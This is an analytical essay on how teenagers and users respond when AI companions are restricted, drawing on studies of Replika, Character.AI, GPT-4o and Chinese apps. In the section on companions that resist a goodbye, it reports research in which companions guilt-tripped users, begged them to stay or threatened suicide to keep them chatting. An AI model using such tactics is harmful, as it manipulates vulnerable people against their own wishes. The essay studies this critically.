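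The book study comes closest to separating publicity from reactance, because it includes banned books that got little attention and states without bans. If reactance were a large part of the effect, loans should have risen much more in states with bans. They rose by about 12.5% there and about 11% in the other states, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

But most people in a state with bans live in districts that didn't ban anything, so the comparison could hide strong reactance among the few who lost access. A different method, which treats a ban in each state as a separate event, gives a rise of about 34% in the state where it happened. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues take this as evidence of a stronger effect close to the ban. The reason might be reactance or the local press, which covered bans in its own state more than bans elsewhere. We can't tell which without figures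 from the libraries that removed the books.

Nobody has yet tested AI companions this way, but a useful experiment would be cheap. Researchers could describe an unfamiliar companion to several hundred teenagers, tell a random half that a new law will stop under-18s from using it, and ask everyone how much they want to try it. Both groups would know about the app, so publicity could not explain a difference between them. The law might still make teenagers think the app is exciting, as an 18 label on a film may, so the description would have to make the app's content clear to both groups. The experiment would also measure only what teenagers say they want, and only for an app they have never used.

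For existing users, researchers could compare a ban with a long breakdown of the same kind of service. Users lose their companion and have the same habits to satisfy in both cases, so any extra longing after the ban would have to come from the prohibition or the news about it. The comparison might miss some reactance, since the students in Brehm's record experiment wanted a record more when it was merely unavailable. Surveys would need to begin before the ban was announced and ask each teenager if they had heard of the app, if they used it and how much they wanted it. If most of the new interest came from teenagers who had never heard of the app before the announcement, reducing publicity about the law would probably do more good than making it less strict.

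## What happened when AI companions were restricted

Companies have taken AI companions away from their users several times since 2023, and users have protested loudly. Protests alone are weak evidence that restricting companions makes them more appealing, because people protest when they lose almost anything they are attached to, whether or not somebody has forbidden it.

### Telling reactance from loss

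Reactance and grief make different predictions as explanations, because people who have never opened a companion app can feel reactance, but only people who had a particular companion can grieve for it.

| | Reactance | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| People who have never used the companion | Some want it more | No change |
| New sign-ups, if people can still join | Rise | Stay flat, or fall if the product is now worse |
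| Anger at the rule | Strong, and mostly about the lost choice | Possible, but mostly about the lost companion |
| Grief for the companion | Not predicted | Strong, especially among the most attached |
| The companion changes, but nobody has restricted anything | Little response | Grief all the same |

The first two rows would be the most informative, because people who never had a companion aren't grieving the loss of one. Even there, a rise could come from publicity, as it probably did with the banned books. But researchers have mostly collected what existing users wrote online, which is evidence of those users' anger and grief and shows almost nothing about anyone else.

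### Replika

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority issued an order against Replika, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. It gave Replika's maker, Luka, 20 days to comply or face a fine. Luka responded by tightening its age checks and removing erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users worldwide. It did not warn them, and many did not know why the change had happened or how long it would last. Replikas that had flirted back the day before now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March, Luka let anyone who had signed up before February restore their old Replika, including erotic role-play.

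De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people on Reddit's Replika forums from January and February 2023. Posts rose from 93 a day before the update to 374 a day after it. Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day and positive posts from 24 to 60, but many of the apparently joyful posts were jokes, nostalgia or tips for getting around the filter. There was no such shift towards negative posts in the same weeks of 2022.

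Sad posts increased to about 43 a day and angry posts to about 30, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that their software had labelled sad, and found that in 40 of them the writer was sad about having lost their Replika altogether. The number of posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, which was still less than 1% of the total.

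The word "refund" appeared in 3 posts before the update and 321 after it. People who asked for refunds presumably valued the updated product less, as they would any product that got worse. They may also have wanted erotic role-play more because they could no longer have it, but the posts can't show this. Similarly, the clearest finding about the women in Miami who had to switch detergents was that they disliked the replacement.

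Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people signed up for Replika after the update, how long they used it, or whether the news made others curious about it. The rise in posts may even include some from newcomers attracted by the controversy. In March, Luka restored erotic role-play for older users but not for people who had joined after 1 February, who had never had it. Researchers seem to have missed this useful comparison. If the newer users resented being excluded, grief over losing the feature could not have been the reason.

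### Grief without a prohibition

De Freitas and colleagues also ran experiments that help separate loss from reactance, although that was not their purpose. In one, they asked 320 people who used various AI companions to imagine that the company had updated the app. Some read that their companion was unchanged, and others that it had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. On a 100-point scale of how much they would mourn, those with the unchanged companion averaged 8 and those with the cold one 51. When the researchers added that users could go back to the old version, mourning over the cold companion fell to 39.

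The option to go back restores both the companion and the user's freedom to choose, so either could explain the fall from 51 to 39. But the fall was modest, and if lost choice were the main reason for the distress, giving people the choice back should have removed most of it.

Another experiment gives stronger evidence that loss explains users' reactions. It asked 302 companion users to imagine an app update that restricted nothing but showed them they were no longer special. Their companion could now talk to thousands more people at once, and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. These users agreed that the app had technically improved, but their mourning averaged 40, compared with 14 among users whose companion had not changed.

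People also seem to expect a different kind of distress from losing a companion than from losing other software. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine that their Replika, their favourite app, their pet and several other things no longer existed. The users expected to be as disappointed about losing the app as about losing the Replika, rating both at about 75 out of 100. But they expected to mourn the Replika more than the app, though less than the pet.

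All these answers are about imagined losses, and people often predict their feelings badly. The 120 Replika users came from the company's own forums, where the most devoted users are likely to gather. Still, the experiments show that removing a companion could cause a lot of distress even without reactance, so users' distress after a ban wouldn't show that the ban had made companions more tempting.

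### Character.AI

Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters on 25 November 2025. The company made this decision itself, while facing lawsuits from parents whose children had harmed themselves or died by suicide.

*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) studied 4,172 members of the company's official community on Discord, a chat service, before the ban. It estimates that half of the most engaged users were aged 13 to 17, and that most had created characters. Some used the characters to calm down after a bad day, some to write stories, and some to work out who they were. The ban therefore took away characters that many teenagers had made, as well as a companion to talk to.

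A user-made character is easier to move than most companions, because its creator could paste its name, description and opening line into another chatbot in a minute. But the copy may not feel like the same character. Some of the Chinese users whom Yuan and colleagues studied could not recreate theirs even from saved conversations.

It is unknown how many teenagers did this, since no survey or traffic data seem to show where Character.AI's under-18s went or how many stopped using companions. The only useful figures come from the company's bankruptcy filing in October 2026. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports that it had roughly 12 million monthly users, including at least 2 million children. It had more than 20 million before the ban, according to Blake and colleagues.

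The fall of about 40% does not show that the ban worked very well, because the ban did not apply to adults, and they must account for much of the fall unless the site had far more children than anyone has reported. Adults had other reasons to leave. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, describes a company that had made its product worse and was still losing a lot of money.

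The figure of 2 million children doesn't show that the ban failed, because the ban ended only open-ended chat. Under-18s could still use the site, and the company had promised them something else to do there. Some of the 2 million may have lied about their age and carried on chatting, while others may never have tried to. Without a count of children from before the ban, we can't tell whether their number rose or fell.

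The bankruptcy may produce better evidence than the ban did. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company says it hopes to find a buyer who will keep the platform running, and will close it otherwise. If it closes, millions of adults will lose their companions even though nobody has banned the companions. Researchers could compare these users' reactions with reactions to a ban, as long as they start questioning users while the site is still open.

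### GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, from most users on 6 and 7 August 2025, when it made GPT-5 the default. Many people treated GPT-4o as a friend, although it was not a companion product. They organised under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model as an option.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, often in the language of bereavement, and 13% complained about losing a tool that people relied on for work. One user had named his chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Few users wrote about moving to another company's chatbot, which makes sense if they thought their companion existed only on OpenAI's servers.

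Lai also scored each post by how strongly it described a loss of choice, then tested whether that score was related to the kind of protest in the post, measured by mentions of rights and consent or of friendship and grief.

| How the post described the loss of choice | Posts | Mentioned rights or consent | Mentioned friendship or grief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only indirectly | 1,410 | 15% | 14% |
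| Explicitly | 41 | 15% | 17% |
| As something "forced" or "imposed" | 31 | 52% | 13% |

People who felt forced were much more likely to write about their rights, but no more likely to write about grief. Lai considers this consistent with reactance. It is also some of the best evidence that reactance and loss are separate responses to the same event.

This evidence is still thin. The 52% represents 16 posts, and all 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts. Someone who writes "forced" is already using political language, so it isn't surprising to find "rights" in the same post. The posts also come from a campaign to bring GPT-4o back, so we can learn little from them about users who accepted the change and got used to GPT-5. They also can't show that anyone wanted GPT-4o more after it was removed than before, which a forbidden-fruit effect would require.

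### China's companion apps

The largest removal so far took place in China in July 2026. New rules prohibited emotional relationships between AI and minors, to curb dependence on chatbots and address the country's record-low birth rate (Mehrotra, 2026, *Falling in love with a chatbot is now off limits for kids*). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent responded by withdrawing their companion apps altogether. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that users were grieving and that some suspected the government of trying to raise the birth rate.

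That suspicion could increase reactance, because people are more likely to resent a rule if they distrust its purpose. A woman who thinks the state deleted her chatbot boyfriend to get her to have a baby has an especially strong reason to be angry. But nobody seems to have counted how many users moved to smaller or foreign services, or asked people who had never used the apps whether they had become curious about them.

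### Losses that seem reversible

Companies reversed two of these restrictions, those on Replika and GPT-4o, at least for existing users. This may have taught users to keep fighting. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) analysed online posts by people whose companions had changed or disappeared. Users who thought the loss was reversible repeatedly tried to undo it. One of them recognised this as an addiction but still couldn't stop. Users who thought the companion was gone for good were more likely to look back on the relationship and accept that it was over.

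The pattern resembles what Laurin and colleagues found in experiments on speed limits and phone bans, where people came to accept a restriction only if it was certain. But these users formed their own beliefs about whether their companions were gone, so a simpler explanation may be that those who missed their companions most were the least willing to believe it.

Checked against the predictions of reactance and loss, the cases look like this.

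| Case | Non-users and new sign-ups | Anger | Grief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Not measured | Increased, much of it about the company and refunds | Increased |
| Character.AI | Total users fell, for several possible reasons | Not measured | Individual accounts only |
| GPT-4o | Not measured | Often about rights, among the few who felt forced | Common |
| China's apps | Not measured | Some distrust of the government's motives | Reported, but not counted |

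There is good evidence that users grieved when AI companions were restricted, and fair evidence that they were angry. There is almost no evidence on whether restrictions attract new users.

### What teenagers wrote about limits

Adults wrote most of the posts about Replika, and probably most of those about GPT-4o. Teenagers' own posts are less hostile to limits than we might expect if reactance were the main response. Namvarpour and colleagues studied Reddit posts about several companion apps, and describe users who wanted platforms to set sensible limits for younger people and block sexual content. These users complained that companies treated sex as the only reason a teenager would use a companion, and removed comfort and creative writing along with the sexual content.

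One user said an app had helped them manage their mental health until it locked them out for being a minor. The user was complaining about losing a way of coping, and would have had the same problem if the app had gone out of business. Another described having a panic attack after waking up to find the site down. Nobody had restricted access that morning, so reactance can't explain the panic.

A third user quit a platform after it asked for a face scan, because she feared hackers and being identified. Brehm might have expected the request to make a teenager in her position want the companion more, and perhaps it did, but she still left. Age checks can evidently reduce use by putting off people who could have passed them, though one post can't show how often this happens.

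Namvarpour and colleagues searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so their sample leaves out people who use companions casually. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of this problem by searching general forums for teenagers and for parents. It analysed 1,489 posts about young people's use of companions from the teenagers' forums and 139 from the parents' forums.

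| | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Described emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Described romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Raised sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Raised attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Mentioned emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Teenagers and parents worried about dependence almost equally often, but parents raised sexual content about seven times as often as teenagers did. Berkane and colleagues suggest that parents notice sexual messages because they stand out when a parent reads the chat, whereas complaining to a chatbot about a fight with a friend looks like any other conversation.

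If a weak justification strengthens reactance, as Brehm expected, the reason a government gives for a limit could matter. Teenagers may find it easier to accept a rule that tackles dependence, which they worry about themselves, than one based on the assumption that they all use companions to flirt. Britain's plan for romantic companions is based on that assumption. However, this evidence comes from posts by people who chose to write about companions, and nobody asked them how they would react to a particular law.

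### Companions that resist a goodbye

The most direct experiments on reactance and AI companions concern the freedom to leave a companion rather than the freedom to use one. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots described companions that coaxed and begged them to stay. One companion threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up.

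De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found milder versions of this on five popular apps, including Replika and Character.AI. They had software hold short conversations and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. In 37% of cases the companion tried to prolong the conversation, for instance by making the user feel guilty or hinting at a secret. A sixth app, designed for wellbeing, never did.

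The researchers tested whether these tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six randomly chosen replies, and people could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Time before leaving | Further messages | Would quit the app (0–100) |
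|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you", and a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Grabbing the user's arm and forbidding them to go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |

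If reactance makes forbidden things attractive, forbidding people to leave should make them more eager to leave. In a sense it did, since readers of the arm-grabbing reply were far more inclined to quit the app than readers of a plain goodbye. But people who received that reply in a real chat stayed about four times as long, mostly because they stopped to answer it, typically with something like "You can't stop me". The researchers coded 250 conversations that continued after one of the five manipulative replies, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving.

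The researchers' analysis suggests that anger helped explain why people wrote more messages and more words, but not why they stayed longer. Curiosity explained why hinting at one more thing worked, and enjoyment explained none of the effects. So reactance made people more active on an app they now liked less. The surge in posts after Replika's update may have been similar, with people writing four times as much about a product they were asking to have back.

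The comparison with a plain goodbye probably exaggerates the effect of manipulation. Unlike a question, "Goodbye and take care" needs no answer, and 43% of those who carried on replied politely. A friendly question about tomorrow's plans might also have kept people for another half a minute. Participants rated their anger after they had finished, so some may have become angry only while arguing. Anger was also not randomly assigned, so its role is less certain than the effect of the companion's replies.

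These experiments support the well-replicated claim that controlling language makes people angry, but they don't test whether forbidding a companion makes people want it. No researchers appear to have published an experiment in which they told a random half of participants that an AI companion was restricted and then measured how much participants wanted it. The study by Cox and colleagues doesn't test this either, because it compared blunt and polite advice from a chatbot that was always available. Claims that forbidden companions become more attractive therefore rest on studies of other products or on the reactions of users who had lost something they loved.

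### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Reminding users that a chatbot is not human takes nothing away from them, so it should cause little grief and only mild reactance. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, think such reminders could do harm for other reasons. In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, they criticised laws that require chatbots to keep giving them.

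Their first objection is that most users already know they are talking to a chatbot. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius says it would be a mistake to expect much from reminders when users "knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation". The second is that reminders could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated. The third, reported by the Milwaukee broadcaster WUWM (2026), is that people who remember they are talking to a machine may confide in it more, although the law does not protect what they tell it as it protects what they tell a doctor or lawyer.

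The first two objections can both be true, because a reminder can hurt people even if it tells them nothing new. A widow, for example, knows that her husband is dead but would not want to be reminded of it every three hours.

The posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied give some support to the first and third objections. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the user knew the chatbot wasn't real. Another could say things to it because no real person was there to judge. A reminder that the chatbot isn't a person might reassure a user like that and encourage them to keep confiding in it.

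Lawmakers can reply that they are thinking of other users, such as a ten-year-old or someone losing touch with reality, who may not be sure what they are talking to. A notice might help these users with little inconvenience to everyone else. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts if companies word and time them carefully. The disagreement is mainly about whether to require the same notice for everyone before anyone knows its effects.

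Neither side has much evidence. The paper is a commentary, not an experiment, and Michigan State University (2026) reports that its authors want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best. The effects of reminders would be much easier to test than those of a ban. A company could show reminders to a random half of its adult users for a month, then compare how long the two groups talked, how much they confided and how lonely they felt.

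## What each kind of limit would probably do

Most of the evidence on restrictions comes from products such as alcohol, cigarettes and Instagram, so a forecast for AI companions has to start from the most similar of these products and allow for how companions differ.

### What makes companions different

The biggest difference between AI companions and beer is that people get attached to a particular companion. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 occasions since February 2023 when a company changed or withdrew a chatbot that people used for companionship. For 19 of them, they used software to look for signs of distress in about seven million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They estimate that the average change raised the odds of a post expressing anxiety by 10% and stress by 6%.

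The reaction was worse when users lost something that kept the relationship going, such as a particular model or a form of role-play. The odds of a post expressing suicidal thoughts were about 46% higher after these changes than after changes that left the relationship intact. Most of the changes were listed partly because users complained about them, so ordinary updates probably cause less distress. The researchers measured distress, not how much anyone wanted the companion. Attachment should make current users fight a limit harder and suffer more from it, but we can infer little from it about children who have never used a companion.

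People can use a chatbot in private more easily than they can drink, so limits on companions will probably be easier to evade than the drinking age, and harder to evaluate. Companions also have a closer substitute than alcohol does, in AI assistants. In the Australian survey by Herbert and colleagues, 23% of companion users had discussed feelings or problems with a companion, and 20% of assistant users had done so with an assistant. Social uses such as role-play and flirting were less common with assistants (28%) than with companions (43%).

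Some chatbot models can also run on a user's own computer, and no law can add an age check to a copy someone has already downloaded. Setting up a local model takes more effort than installing an app, so this is mainly a way around the limits for determined users, unless somebody else hosts the model on an unregulated website.

The table gives a forecast for each kind of limit. Total use means use across every service, and the last column shows how confident we can be that total use would not rise.

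| Limit | Wanting | Total use | Place of use | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders and warnings | Little change | Little change | No change | High |
| Time limits | Some frustration among heavy users | Fewer hours, about as many users | Some switch apps when their time runs out | Moderate |
| Feature bans | Users miss the old version and like the new one less | Falls somewhat | Services that still have the features | Moderate |
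| Age limits | May rise slightly, mainly among children new to the idea | Falls, by more if companies check ages properly | General assistants, or the same app with a false age | Moderate, or fairly high with good checks |
| Removal for everyone | Attached users long for it | Falls, mostly among casual users | Rival services and downloaded models | Moderate |

### Reminders and warnings

The closest evidence is on cigarette and snack warnings, which annoyed people but still led some of them to choose differently. A test on chatbots gave a weaker result. In *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), 45 frequent chatbot users spent two weeks with a browser extension that marked possible problems in a chatbot's replies, such as flattery or claims to have human feelings. Nearly all of them said they had become more aware of the risks, but this did not necessarily change what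 they did. One participant reported putting less emotion into their messages after noticing how much the chatbot flattered them.

California's notice will probably do less than the extension, because its content is the same whatever the chatbot has just written. Many users may never see it, because it is due only after three hours of continuing conversation, and Blake and colleagues quote a Character.AI co-founder's figure of about two hours' use a day. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) suggests notifying users when a conversation turns from a task to emotional support, which would reach many more users. That change might make the notice more useful, or it might only make it more irritating.

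### Time limits

Character.AI briefly limited under-18s to two hours of conversation a day before it ended their open-ended chats. Even a limit equal to average use can reduce total use substantially. Suppose three teenagers use a companion for half an hour, an hour and a half, and four hours a day, an average of two hours. A two-hour limit would affect only the heaviest user but cut the group's total from six hours a day to four.

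This assumes that she stops when her time runs out. If each app counts her time separately, she can spend two hours on one and two on another. A limit would work better if her phone counted her time on all chatbots together, but the phone would then have to distinguish companionship from homework.

Time limits are unlikely to attract new users, since a cap on long sessions matters little to someone who has never used a companion. They may annoy existing users, depending on when they take effect. Cox and colleagues cite research by Meinhardt and others in which attempts to reduce social media use provoked reactance when they didn't suit the user's situation. Cutting someone off during a panic attack would be an extreme example. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists some gentler designs from earlier research, including a screen that gradually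 dims so that people can prepare to stop. There is less evidence on time limits than on warnings or age limits, so this forecast relies more on reasoning.

### Feature bans

Replika's removal of erotic role-play is the closest case. Its users wanted the old version back, and many wanted refunds. Another company, Chai, tried limiting the visible chat history to the last 14 days, and users objected that they liked to reread old conversations and resume them. New York's twelve-hour limit on a chatbot's memory of personal matters is much stricter, so teenagers attached to a chatbot will probably notice it quickly.

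Do and colleagues found five cases in which a company limited what users could discuss or role-play. They judged that all five had disrupted the relationship, even though users could still open the app. A feature ban may therefore cause almost as much grief as removing the companion.

Non-users would probably react very differently. They have no old version to miss, and a chatbot that can't flatter them or remember their secrets is probably less tempting than one that can. There is also no banned product for news coverage to publicize.

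Where users go depends on how many companies have to follow the rule. Bernstein argues that a company will lose users to competitors if it alone makes its companion safer. New York's law applies to general assistants as well as companions, so teenagers there will have fewer alternatives than Replika's users had in 2023.

### Age limits

The American drinking age and Australia's social media age limit are the best comparisons for an age limit on AI companions. The drinking age reduced drinking among people close to 21, and the social media limit seems to have reduced use slightly even though platforms barely enforced it. An age limit on companions should also reduce use, and good age checks could make a large difference because current ones are so weak. The Australian regulator eSafety examined four companion services and found that none had meaningful age checks and that they mostly relied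 on users to state their own age.

The worst design would be a well-publicized ban with weak checks, because every teenager would learn that companions are forbidden but could still get them almost as easily as before.

A limit only on romantic chatbots, as Britain plans, would affect a small part of what teenagers do with chatbots. Of the Australian teenagers who had used an assistant or a companion, 7% had used one for flirting, romance or dating.

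An age limit would also affect some groups of children more than others. In the same survey, 8% of all children had used a companion, compared with 17% of those with a diagnosed mental health condition and 27% of the 96 teenagers who identified as sexually diverse. Some children in these groups may have few people to confide in, so they are among those lawmakers most want to protect, but also among those who would lose the most from a limit.

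### Removal for everyone

The closest evidence is China's block on Instagram, which cut the number of people posting by about half. A companion would probably lose at least as many users if it disappeared from app stores and its website closed. Removing only the app would do much less. When SpicyChat, a companion service, was removed from Apple's App Store, its users could move to the web version. They complained about the inconvenience, but Do and colleagues did not count the removal as a break in the relationship. Bernstein's proposal to enforce the law through app stores would therefore work poorly against companions that run in a browser.

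Total use is harder to predict, because adults would lose their companions too and could legally look for others. Even national rules seldom remove every companion service. Yuan and colleagues report that some Chinese services closed, some dropped companion features and others continued with restrictions around the time China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026. They caution that the timing doesn't prove the rules caused each change.

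### How many newcomers would cancel out the benefit

A limit can attract some new users and still reduce use overall. Let *u* be the share of children who use companions before the limit, *k* the share of those users who continue, and *r* the share of non-users who start because of the limit. Afterwards, the share using companions is *uk* + (1 − *u*)*r*. This is higher than *u* only if

*r* > *u*(1 − *k*) / (1 − *u*).

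In the Australian survey, 8% of children had used a companion. At that rate, a school of 1,000 children would have 80 users and 920 non-users. If a limit led half the users to stop, use would rise only if more than 40 non-users, or about 4.3%, started. If only a fifth of the users stopped, use would rise if more than 16 non-users, or about 1.7%, started.

But the 8% includes children who had tried a companion once and stopped, so the table also uses the 4% who had used one in the past four weeks and the 17% figure for children with a diagnosed mental health condition. The shares who continue are illustrative.

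| Share who use companions | New users needed if 80% continue | New users needed if 50% continue |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.8% of non-users | 2.1% of non-users |
| 8% | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| 17% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

Library loans of the most banned books rose by about 12%. If 4% of non-users would have started using companions within a year without a limit, a 12% rise in that share would add only about half a percentage point, too little to increase overall use in any row of the table. If 8% of children use companions and 80% of them continue, the number of new users would have to rise by more than 40% for overall use to increase.

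The fewer people use a product, the fewer new users it takes for a ban to increase its use. If 0.5% of children use an obscure app and half of them continue after a ban, total use rises if more than about one in 400 non-users starts. A law that draws wide attention to a little-known app is therefore much more likely to backfire than a law about companions in general, so lawmakers would be wise not to name apps.

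Newcomers would also have to keep using companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion every day for 21 days or played word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. The participants had not sought out a forbidden chatbot, so they may have been less keen than children attracted by a ban. But if only one newcomer in four kept using a companion, the 4.3% in the table would rise to about 17%.

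A modest forbidden-fruit effect could increase use substantially, but only under a limit that is very easy to get around. Suppose children's desire for an AI companion follows a bell curve and the keenest 8% use one. If a ban made every child keener by 0.25 standard deviations, roughly the effect of scarcity on shoppers, and companions were as easy to get as before, use would rise by half, to about 12%. If getting a companion also took enough extra effort to offset the added desire, use would stay at 8%, and any further effort would reduce it.

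### When moving users does more harm

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 teenagers use a companion before a limit takes effect. Afterwards, 50 stop, 30 stay and 20 move to a service *m* times as harmful. If each user of the original companion suffers one unit of harm, and stopping ends the harm, total harm goes from 100 units to 30 + 20*m*. The total rises only if *m* is more than 3.5.

The result depends heavily on how many people stop. If only 10 stopped and 60 moved, total harm would rise once the new service was about 1.2 times as harmful as the old one. Stopping may also not end the harm right away. If 50 stopped but each still suffered a fifth of a unit of harm, perhaps from grief, the threshold would fall from 3.5 times to 3.

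Those who move will not all go to the same place. Suppose that 15 of the 20 choose a general assistant half as harmful as the companion, and the other five find an unmoderated website. The website would have to be more than 12.5 times as harmful as the companion for total harm to rise. But even if total harm fell, those five could be worse off, and one of them could die. A government that cares most about preventing the worst cases should therefore consider them separately.

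### Making a limit easier to accept

Lawmakers can design a limit to provoke less resentment, and the best evidence is for changing its wording. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, polite advice from a chatbot made people less angry than blunt advice (by 0.70 standard deviations) and made them feel less threat to their freedom (by 0.77). The paper also cites a study by Carpenter and Pascual in which people found a direct request less threatening, and complied more often, if it ended by saying they were free to refuse. That ending would suit a reminder to take a break, but it would be dishonest in a notice about a ban.

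Some of the benefit of politeness may have come from giving reasons. The polite example messages from Cox and colleagues include "as it could be a healthier option for you", while the blunt ones only tell people what to do. An experiment that varied tone and reasons separately could show which matters more. Dependence would be a good reason to test first, since teenagers worry about it themselves.

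The best tests of certainty are the experiments by Laurin and colleagues on speed limits and phone bans, in which people accepted a rule more readily if it was definitely coming. For companions, the evidence comes from users' own accounts. *"Death" of a Chatbot* recommends giving users an explicit ending rather than leaving them unsure whether the companion will return, and reports that no major platform had designed one. A firm date and a final conversation would follow that advice, though a government can't honestly promise teenagers that a law will never change.

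Giving notice may reduce grief. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *No Time to Say Goodbye*, had 26 people talk to a companion that then either ended the relationship suddenly or warned them first. Those who were warned felt less loss, and the warning helped the most attached people most. With so few participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Do and colleagues found no clear difference in immediate distress between changes that companies had properly announced and those they had not, though signs of depression grew faster after the unannounced ones.

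Advance notice could also increase reactance, which should be strongest just before people lose a freedom, and it gives them time to prepare a way around the rule. A few weeks' notice is probably a reasonable compromise.

Some evidence also supports offering alternatives. When companies gave users no practical help, the odds of a post expressing loneliness were about 49% higher after the change, relative to cases where they offered help such as a refund, a copy of users' conversations or details of mental health services. The estimate is based on 19 events, few of which included any help, and companies that offer help may also treat their users better in other ways.

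Help of this kind can conflict with the purpose of a law. Exporting a teenager's chatbot boyfriend to another app may spare her some grief, but it also makes it easier for her to continue the relationship there. Putting her in touch with a counsellor or a youth group would fit an age limit better. There is also little sign that notice or help makes people want a companion less. Kim and colleagues report that the warning had no negative commercial impact, which suggests it did not put people off the product, though 26 participants are too few to be sure. The argument for giving notice and help is therefore mainly that it is kind to do so.

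### A study that could decide the matter

Existing data could provide a quick first test. Do and colleagues recorded the reason for each of the 30 changes they studied. Fifteen were made for safety or to comply with rules, and most of the rest were made for commercial reasons, such as a company running out of money. The researchers did not test whether the reason affected users' reactions. If prohibition adds to the pain of losing a companion, users should have reacted more strongly to safety or compliance changes than to similar commercial ones. This comparison would not show how non-users respond to restrictions.

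Researchers could use American state laws to study non-users, because the laws start at different times. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the main duties in California's on 1 July. Researchers could question the same teenagers before and after these dates, along with teenagers in states that have no such law. They should measure interest and also ask each teenager, out of the parents' hearing, about attempts to get a companion and any substitutes. Records from the teenagers' phones would help check the answers.

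Any baseline in New York or California would come after news that the governor had signed the law, when interest may already have risen. Researchers would do better to survey teenagers in several states that are still debating bills, then wait to see which ones pass a law.

News of a law also crosses state borders, as it did with the banned books. If teenagers everywhere become curious, comparing states won't reveal the effect. The surveys should therefore tell only a random half of the non-users about the law, similar to the experiment already suggested for an unfamiliar companion.

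The study would need a large but feasible sample. Suppose again that 4% of non-users would start within a year without a law. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 1.7 percentage points, researchers would need about 2,500 non-users in each group. For a rise of 4.3 points, they would need about 500. In practice they would need more, because teenagers in the same state resemble each other and some would drop out. The study would measure *u*, *k* and *r* directly, so researchers wouldn't have to guess whether the newcomers outnumbered the users who stopped.

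JCOTS recommends that legislators review the effects of chatbot laws after passing them. If the research starts only then, there will be no record of what teenagers wanted before the law, so the first survey has to be done before the bill passes.
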